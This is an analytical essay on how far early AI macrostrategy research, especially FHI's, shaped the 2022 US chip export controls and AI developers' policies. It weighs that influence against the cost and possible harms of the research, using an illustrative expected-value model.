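Making a claim years early matters little if nobody read the paper. Even a clear path from a paper to an official's decision proves little if the official would have made the same decision anyway. The evidence of influence is biased in both directions. Researchers and their funders like to claim influence, but an official who has to defend a trade rule to Congress gains nothing by crediting a philosopher who writes about superintelligence, so some real influence probably goes unrecorded.

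### The October 2022 chip controls

The best evidence of influence on a government comes from the American chip controls, because several people who had called for such controls later helped to write them. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reconstructed the decision from interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. It names the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up, as two bodies that had argued for the controls beforehand. Gregory Allen, who co-wrote the 2017 Harvard study on AI and national security, called them the two most influential institutions outside government on the subject.

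Their published proposals came well before the decision. Khan and Flynn (2020) argued in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* that China would find it "nearly impossible" to develop or maintain advanced chip factories if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands stopped selling it the equipment. A CSET brief identified photolithography machines as a key constraint and proposed that the three countries control them together. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* (2021) told the president to be "judicious" and to aim export controls at particular technologies. The commission also wanted all three countries to refuse licences for advanced chipmaking tools by default.

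By 2021 many of these people worked for President Biden. Saif Khan, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra had all written for CSET. Jason Matheny had led it, and Chris McGuire had led research at NSCAI. The Wire China reports that they had instructions to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment as early as the presidential transition. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the policy.

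Two people and a funder connect this group to early macrostrategy. Carrick Flynn, Khan's co-author, was on FHI's governance team in 2017. He had arrived with a Yale law degree and volunteered for what Bostrom remembers as "the lowest-level office tasks". Matheny, also an FHI alumnus, links more of the relevant institutions than any paper does. He ran the intelligence research agency that commissioned the 2017 Harvard study, then led CSET, sat on NSCAI and worked in the White House while officials prepared the controls. Open Philanthropy, which became FHI's most important funder, also paid to set up CSET.

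The path test goes well, at least from 2019 onwards, but the independence test goes much worse. According to CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, Chinese leaders consider the decisive moment to be April 2018, when Washington imposed very strict export controls on the telecoms company ZTE. Hwang's paper on computing power had come out only the month before and can't have been the cause. In 2019 the Trump administration restricted sales to Huawei, but suppliers got around this by shipping goods from outside the United States, which didn't count as American exports. In 2020 the administration closed the gap with the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made anywhere with American technology. It also restricted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Dutch government to limit ASML's sales.

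None of this needed a theory of advanced AI. McGuire himself gives the Trump administration credit for having "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools". Earlier measures had mostly punished particular companies, while the 2022 rule covered a whole class of AI chips, and the means of making them, for an entire country.

The rule also differed from what CSET had proposed. Khan and Flynn wanted to deny China the equipment so that it would stay dependent on imported chips, which democracies could then withhold from particular users and uses. CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* likewise recommended "targeted" controls on the chips themselves. Biden's officials instead blocked sales of the most advanced AI chips outright, which one industry analyst told The Wire China was among the biggest surprises in the rule. They also acted before their allies had agreed, and the Netherlands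 and Japan followed in January 2023. The restrictions on equipment can therefore be traced to these papers more clearly than the ban on chips, which is the part most people now associate with AI strategy.

In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, Buchanan says he became convinced between about 2018 and 2020 that computing power was central. He was persuaded by research on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more computing power, and then by GPT-3. In 2020 he wrote an article urging Washington to focus less on data and more on computing power. He doesn't credit Bostrom or FHI for this view. He also says the controls made sense without any assumption about AGI, and that officials justified them partly by citing nuclear weapons and codebreaking. If that is right, the policy didn't depend on the most distinctive belief of early macrostrategy, that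 machines may soon surpass people.

One remark in the interview does sound like FHI's search for crucial considerations. Once the controls were under way, Matheny asked how many similar opportunities existed, and whether the government could do the same for ten other things. Officials later found something comparable in biology equipment, but Buchanan knows of no other opportunity on the same scale.

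A reasonable guess is that these people brought the controls forward by a year or two. Biden approved the controls in early 2022, months before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject, and an administration without this group would probably have waited until after that to restrict AI chips. However, Washington was already tightening restrictions on Chinese chipmakers, and ChinaTalk's guest might overestimate his own team's importance. According to a former official, China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 also made action easier. Most of the credit belongs to research and recruitment after 2018. Gwern's 2012 essay came much earlier, but nothing connects it to the decision.

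### Developers' security and release policies

Some founders of AI companies read the early work and acknowledged it. In February 2015 Sam Altman recommended *Superintelligence* on his blog as the best thing he had seen on the subject, and he co-founded OpenAI that December. In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI warned of a race without enough time for safety. It promised to stop competing with a careful project that got close to AGI first, and to help it instead. It predicted that concerns about safety and security would lead it to publish less.

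The charter's promise to help a rival resembles the advice to merge teams drawn from the 2013 model, and its passage on publishing resembles Bostrom's 2017 paper on openness. The charter cites neither, so the similarities are evidence of a shared way of thinking rather than of borrowing from a particular paper. But a company that had only copied its policies from the software industry would be unlikely to promise to help a competitor.

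The 2018 report on malicious uses had a short path to OpenAI's 2019 decision on releasing GPT-2, because Brundage and Clark worked on the report and then almost directly on the decision. FHI had organised the workshop that led to the report.

The report's ideas about publication were mostly borrowed, as it acknowledged by urging AI researchers to adopt practices from fields such as computer security. Biologists had already faced the question of whether to publish dangerous findings. After two studies that some people thought might help the makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed in 2003 to screen papers for dangerous information and take outside advice on them. Bostrom and colleagues cite this agreement as an informal way to lift the unilateralist's curse, though it was made a decade before their theory appeared.

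They also cite a failure of secrecy that looks much like an open-weight release. In the late 1970s, perhaps four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was undemocratic. Arguments about whether secrecy protects the public or a small elite were already familiar before there were language models to publish.

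Ideas about information security can be traced through more documented steps, from Zabel and Muehlhauser's post and its follow-up to RAND's security levels and Google DeepMind's use of them. Matheny was running RAND when it published the levels. But almost all of these steps date from 2019 or later.

AI companies would have protected their models to some extent anyway, because a business that has spent $100 million on a model has a commercial reason to prevent its theft. AI strategists added a reason to defend against the best spies in the world, which costs more than the commercial loss alone might justify. This framework also came from older fields. Anthropic, for example, loosely modelled its AI safety levels on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

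### Common knowledge, or knowledge nobody had applied

A sceptic can make a strong case that these claims repackaged existing ideas. Every mechanism was available in an economics textbook or a history of the Cold War, and Vinge had applied the most important one to AI in 1993. When governments finally acted, they used laws and habits that trade officials already had, and the official who has spoken most fully about his reasons credits experiments by AI developers. On computing power, several of the best-known early writers tended towards the wrong view. Sandberg himself concedes that people outside the institute often did "the lion's share of field building". On this view, once GPT-3 existed, any competent analyst would have thought of races, theft and chips within weeks, since analysts consider such things whenever a valuable technology appears.

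Economists had models of patent races for more than thirty years before FHI added the risk of a disaster to one, though nothing had stopped them from doing it themselves. Sandberg says that many of the topics FHI took up had met with "sneers of derision". An idea that anyone could apply to a new problem isn't common knowledge in any useful sense if nobody will apply it because the problem sounds absurd. Hwang in 2018 and Buchanan in 2020 still had to argue that computing power deserved more attention, although the relevant facts had been public for years.

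Applying an old idea can also take work. The applications produced new advice about whether rivals should know each other's progress, which you can't learn from a patent race, and about what an altruistic scientist should do with a dangerous discovery, which you can't learn from an auction.

This defence is convincing for work that was early. Bostrom's 2002 principle of differential technological development, and "Racing to the Precipice" and "The Unilateralist's Curse", which circulated from 2013, appeared about a decade or more before governments and the public took advanced AI seriously. The defence doesn't work for the claims about chips or security, where the detailed arguments came only a few years before the decisions and mostly from people outside FHI. It hardly applies to the claims about states either, since governments had never stopped funding AI. The race model was original,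 but it had little to do with the chip controls, so its originality doesn't count towards the claims about chips.

| Claim | What already existed | What the early work added | Path to a decision | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective technology first | Drexler's shields (1986) | A general rule and a name | Grant-makers discussed it | A useful generalisation |
| Race dynamics | Vinge (1993), patent races | A model of how hostility, numbers and knowledge affect safety | OpenAI's charter uses similar reasoning | The most original |
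| Unilateralist's curse | Winner's curse (1971), jury models (1998) | A warning and a rule for well-meaning people who can act alone | None documented | Old mathematics, valuable new use |
| Information security | Atomic espionage | Little before 2019 | Clear, through RAND's levels | Borrowed, with the main work done later |
| Compute as a chokepoint | Cold War export controls | A case for applying them to AI hardware (2018) | Strong, through CSET and its staff | A new combination, mostly made outside FHI |
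| Central role of states | The Manhattan Project, Strategic Computing | A forecast of nationalisation, so far unfulfilled | Some forecasters joined governments | Borrowed |

The race dynamics entry is the most debatable, because someone who cares only about the basic warning could reasonably credit Vinge. His essay was widely read among people interested in superhuman AI, including several who later worked on AI strategy. The 2013 model is included because it added results that Vinge didn't have, although later research showed that the most surprising one, about public information, applies more narrowly.

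## What lasting claims show about the returns to research

A claim can be true, original and early but still do no good, because nobody acts on it or because the people who act on it make things worse. So whether early macrostrategy was worth doing depends on much more than how many of its claims lasted.

### Why being right counts for so little

The expected benefit of publishing a claim is roughly a product:

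*T* × *N* × *A* × *V*

*T* is the chance that the claim is true, and *N* is the chance that people would not have learned it in time anyway. *A* is the chance that somebody acts on it, and *V* is the value of what they do. The return is this benefit minus the cost of the research and any harm it causes.

The numbers below are only an illustration.

| Situation | *T* | *N* | *A* | Benefit as a share of *V* |
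|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4.8% |
| Later events confirm the claim | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 6% |
| Decision-makers are twice as likely to act | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 9.6% |
| Hardly anyone else would have found it in time | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 19% |

Finding out in 2026 that a claim was right raises the estimated benefit by only 25%. Raising *N* from 0.2 to 0.8 quadruples it, but a list of successful predictions contains no information about *N*.

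The factors also trade off against each other. A broad claim, such as that spies will want valuable technology, is likely to be true, but other people would probably have thought of it in time. A claim that nobody else would have made is more likely to be wrong, and officials are less likely to act on it because it sounds strange. The claims that lasted therefore tend to have a low *N*.

Because the factors multiply, a failure in any one wipes out the rest. For example, FHI researchers set up a Covid forecasting project that reached 10,000 users a day, according to Sandberg. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, reports that the project's leader, Jan Kulveit, wanted to expand it to cover the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. Donors offered the money, but the grant would have been too difficult for the university to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software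 engineers. The expansion never happened, regardless of how good the forecasts were.

### What the early institutes cost

The main sources of income Sandberg lists for FHI's first decade total about £4.2 million, or roughly £400,000 a year. James Martin's school at Oxford provided £2.5 million, the reinsurance company Amlin £0.9 million and private donors £760,000. The total excludes some project grants, including $1.8 million that FHI researchers won from the Future of Life Institute in 2015. The money paid for *Superintelligence*, the race model and the paper on the unilateralist's curse, as well as much work on insurance and human enhancement.

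Open Philanthropy then gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, more than three times the earlier total. It also gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017. FHI grew from three salaried researchers and a director to about 40 staff. Some of them could have earned far more elsewhere, so the real cost was higher than the budgets.

The first decade of research still cost very little, about £4.2 million. If it had produced only one claim with a benefit of 4.8% of *V*, the value of acting on that claim, it would have paid for itself as long as *V* was at least about £88 million. The researchers thought the survival of humanity was at stake, and even someone who thinks they exaggerated a thousandfold would consider £4.2 million a small amount to spend. Any serious objection to the research has to be that it changed almost nothing or did harm, rather than that it cost too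 much.

### The people it trained

Sandberg thinks FHI did unexpectedly well for what began as a three-year project. His case for high returns rests mainly on what a small group can do by working on a subject before it becomes fashionable, and less on particular claims. FHI helped to create fields, and other organisations grew out of it. Its administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. FHI also pioneered systematic surveys of AI experts, which are now common. It hired people on two- or three-year contracts and offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them, so most of the people it trained went on to work elsewhere.

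Ough adds that Owain Evans worked with two of FHI's research scholars to produce a test of models' truthfulness, which major developers still use. Katja Grace, Evans and others began the project that became AI Impacts, which collects evidence about the future of AI.

This argument depends on trained people having been scarce, which they were, and not on any of the six claims being original. Fortune (2025) quotes Sam Altman as saying it is "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that people were afraid to talk to him about it. In a field that small, someone who had already spent two years on the subject was hard to replace.

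FHI's success is hard to measure, because a count of its alumni and successor organisations shows that it had a large effect but not that the effect was good. Sandberg compares FHI to an organism that left many descendants, but he concedes that many of them have different goals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later forecast a government project to build AGI, was once an intern there. Ough lists reinforcement learning from human feedback among the achievements of FHI's alumni, because Paul Christiano and Jan Leike helped create it after a period at the institute. Critics of alignment research put the same method at the top of their list of ways safety researchers sped up dangerous AI.

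### One claim, opposite policies

Luke Muehlhauser, who made grants for AI strategy research at Open Philanthropy, had a less favorable view of what the field had learned. Some years after the early period, he wrote that a lack of strategic clarity was the main obstacle to reducing the risk from AI. He thought it was very hard to tell which intermediate goals would reduce the risk and which would increase it. Even people with the same values and fears disagreed about when and how suddenly advanced AI would arrive, how hard it would be to align, and what success would look like.

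If the early claims had been good guides to action, a funder who knew them well should have had an easier time. Muehlhauser wanted more strategy research, but his complaint is the best evidence for the view that the returns had been low because the claims were too general to guide choices.

The 2013 race model illustrates the problem, because its public-information formula, *Δ*/*e*, gives two ways to make the leader safer. Suppose the lead *Δ* is 0.2 and the enmity *e* is 1, so safety is 20% of the maximum. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would raise safety to 40%. The first option supports racing ahead, and the second supports making peace. But if an attempt to double the lead also doubles the enmity, safety stays at 20%. A government can't learn from the model whether its rival will react that way.

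People have argued both for slowing AI development and for staying ahead in it. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter wanted the ability to slow down. Aschenbrenner argued in a 2024 essay that the United States needed a healthy lead over China, partly to give itself room to make AI safe. Amodei has argued for slowing the field while keeping Anthropic near the front of it.

Altman gave a more commercial version in an email to OpenAI's board in October 2022. The email came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against him, and Willison, a software developer, quoted it on his blog in July 2026. Altman wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before the rival company Stability or somebody else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Armstrong, Bostrom and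 Shulman also recommended fewer competitors in their 2013 paper, but they wanted teams to merge, while Altman wanted to deter new ones by releasing a model first.

Information security has the same ambiguity. The danger of theft is a reason to give as few people as possible access to a model's weights. It is also a reason to send in inspectors, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether the company guards the weights properly or what it does with a model that only it can use. Supporters of secrecy and supporters of oversight can agree on the facts about espionage and theft but disagree about whether the company deserves more trust than its inspectors.

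This affects the value of the research. If 60% of the people who act on a claim choose a policy worth *V* and the other 40% choose one that does equal harm, the average value of acting is only 0.2*V*, and the 4.8% in the example falls to about 1%. If people are equally likely to choose either policy, even a true claim is worth nothing.

The lasting claims are general, but they can still guide choices by ruling out some policies. Someone who accepts the race argument shouldn't build a plan on one company's unconditional promise to pause, and someone who accepts the security argument shouldn't rely on a chatbot's filters if thieves can steal the model's weights. Avoiding a bad plan is useful, though less useful than finding a good one.

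### Founders who read the warnings

Early writing about the dangers of superintelligence may have persuaded people to build it. The evidence for this comes largely from the founders of AI companies. Nielsen makes a similar charge against alignment research.

In *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), a podcast transcript, the Anthropic co-founder recalls reading *Superintelligence* in about 2016 and immediately deciding that he had to join OpenAI, then a tiny lab with little reputation. He became a lead author on the GPT-3 paper, and his demonstrations to Microsoft helped OpenAI raise a billion dollars. At the end of 2020, he and several colleagues left to start Anthropic because they felt that safety wasn't OpenAI's top priority. A book that warned against a rush to superintelligence therefore led Mann to work at two of the companies now leading it.

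Mann says the book made the danger real to him by describing how hard it would be to get an AI trained with the methods of the time even to understand human values. That isn't one of the six lasting claims. Language models do understand human values, and Mann has become more hopeful as a result. He was therefore persuaded partly by an argument that has mostly failed.

In May 2015, three months after recommending *Superintelligence*, Altman wrote to Musk that it was probably impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. Musk had also praised the book publicly. According to Ough, his later donation to FHI was the first major funding for technical work on AI safety. The same concern led him to help found and fund OpenAI, a new competitor.

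DeepMind was founded in 2010, four years before *Superintelligence* was published, so the book can't have inspired its founding. Yudkowsky's influence is easier to document. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits him with inspiring one of DeepMind's co-founders and helping connect the company with the investor Peter Thiel. She also describes how Thiel and Altman later discussed DeepMind's progress. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI, and suggested that he might one day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize for this.

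After OpenAI was founded, funders concerned about AI safety supported it. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in return for a board seat, eight times its grant to MIRI that year.

The early writing's influence on the AI companies is better documented than its influence on almost any government policy, because the people who made the decisions have described it themselves. It is much less clear what would have happened without that writing. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. Ilya Sutskever, whom Altman recruited as OpenAI's chief scientist, had made his name with AlexNet, an image-recognition program that Bostrom's work had not influenced. Large language models would surely have arrived without *Superintelligence*, though perhaps some years later and with fewer companies competing to build them.

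The size of the harm depends on how much the writing sped up AI and on how much the lost time would have reduced risk. Suppose the writing brought advanced AI forward by one year. If an extra year of preparation would have cut the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, the harm is 2% of the value at stake, less than the 4.8% benefit in the example. At six points, the harm is larger than the benefit. Amodei, who sees little value in a slowdown as late as 2023, would presumably consider the harm small. People who think that safety depends on slow theoretical work would consider it much larger.

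Defenders can also point out that someone was going to lead these companies, and that readers of Bostrom may have been more careful than the people who would otherwise have led them. OpenAI's charter and the pauses of 2026 fit this view. But Anthropic's founders thought OpenAI wasn't careful enough, and they responded by starting another company that joined the race. The case for negative returns is therefore plausible but unproven. The lasting claims can't refute it, because an accurate warning about a technology can still attract people to build it.

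### The value of one more study

Even if the early work had excellent returns on average, a funder's decision in 2026 should depend on the return to the next study, which could be close to zero.

According to FHI's own accounts, its first £4.2 million paid for nearly all of its AI work that people now remember. But a large part of the £13.3 million it received in 2018 remained unspent, because the philosophy faculty could hire few people even before the 2020 freeze. For a donor considering whether to give more in 2019, the fame of *Superintelligence* was irrelevant if FHI couldn't use the money to hire anyone. Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with fewer restrictions is worth more than a large sum.

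Crowding has a similar effect. When only a few people studied AI strategy, *N* might have been 0.8 for a good idea. Now that companies, governments and universities employ people to think about races, theft and chips, *N* might be 0.05. With the other factors unchanged, the benefit falls from 19% to 1.2%. Officials listen more than they did, but even if that doubled *A* to 0.6, the benefit would only rise to 2.4%.

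Muehlhauser doubts the value of the typical next study for a different reason. He came to think that one-off papers and blog posts of fewer than a hundred pages usually add little to strategic understanding, even when done well, because they can't examine a question thoroughly enough to persuade anyone or support later work. They may still help with narrower, tactical questions. He learned more from efforts that took the equivalent of one to five years of full-time work, such as Saif Khan's series of papers on the chip supply chain. After the first five papers, Muehlhauser still couldn't tell whether Khan was making real progress. By about the eighth, two years in, he could see that Khan had investigated most of the important premises and objections, and that the papers together supported a particular set of policies.

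One critic replied that Khan's series was itself made of short papers, each of which others could read and criticise before he wrote the next. Muehlhauser accepted that small pieces can add up, but said this almost never works when different authors build on each other's short papers, because the background knowledge stays with whoever did the earlier work. If he is right, a study has little value on its own, and the return goes to a funder who pays for the whole series.

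The early record seems to contradict him, because some very short pieces of work lasted. Differential technological development took up a few paragraphs of one paper, and the race model and the unilateralist's curse each took one short paper. But this work named a problem or showed how it arises, which a few pages can do when nobody has tried before. Khan, by contrast, spent years deciding which machines to keep from which country. A short paper can still be very valuable in a field with as little prior work as AI strategy had in 2002, but hardly any part of AI strategy has so little now.

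The risk of doing harm by drawing people into AI has also fallen. In 2014 a bestseller about superintelligence could draw founders and investors into a neglected field. By 2026 so much money is going into AI that one more paper on its importance will hardly attract anyone who wasn't already coming. Even someone who believes the early writing did more harm than good has little reason to oppose the next study on those grounds, unless it contains a method that makes AI more capable.
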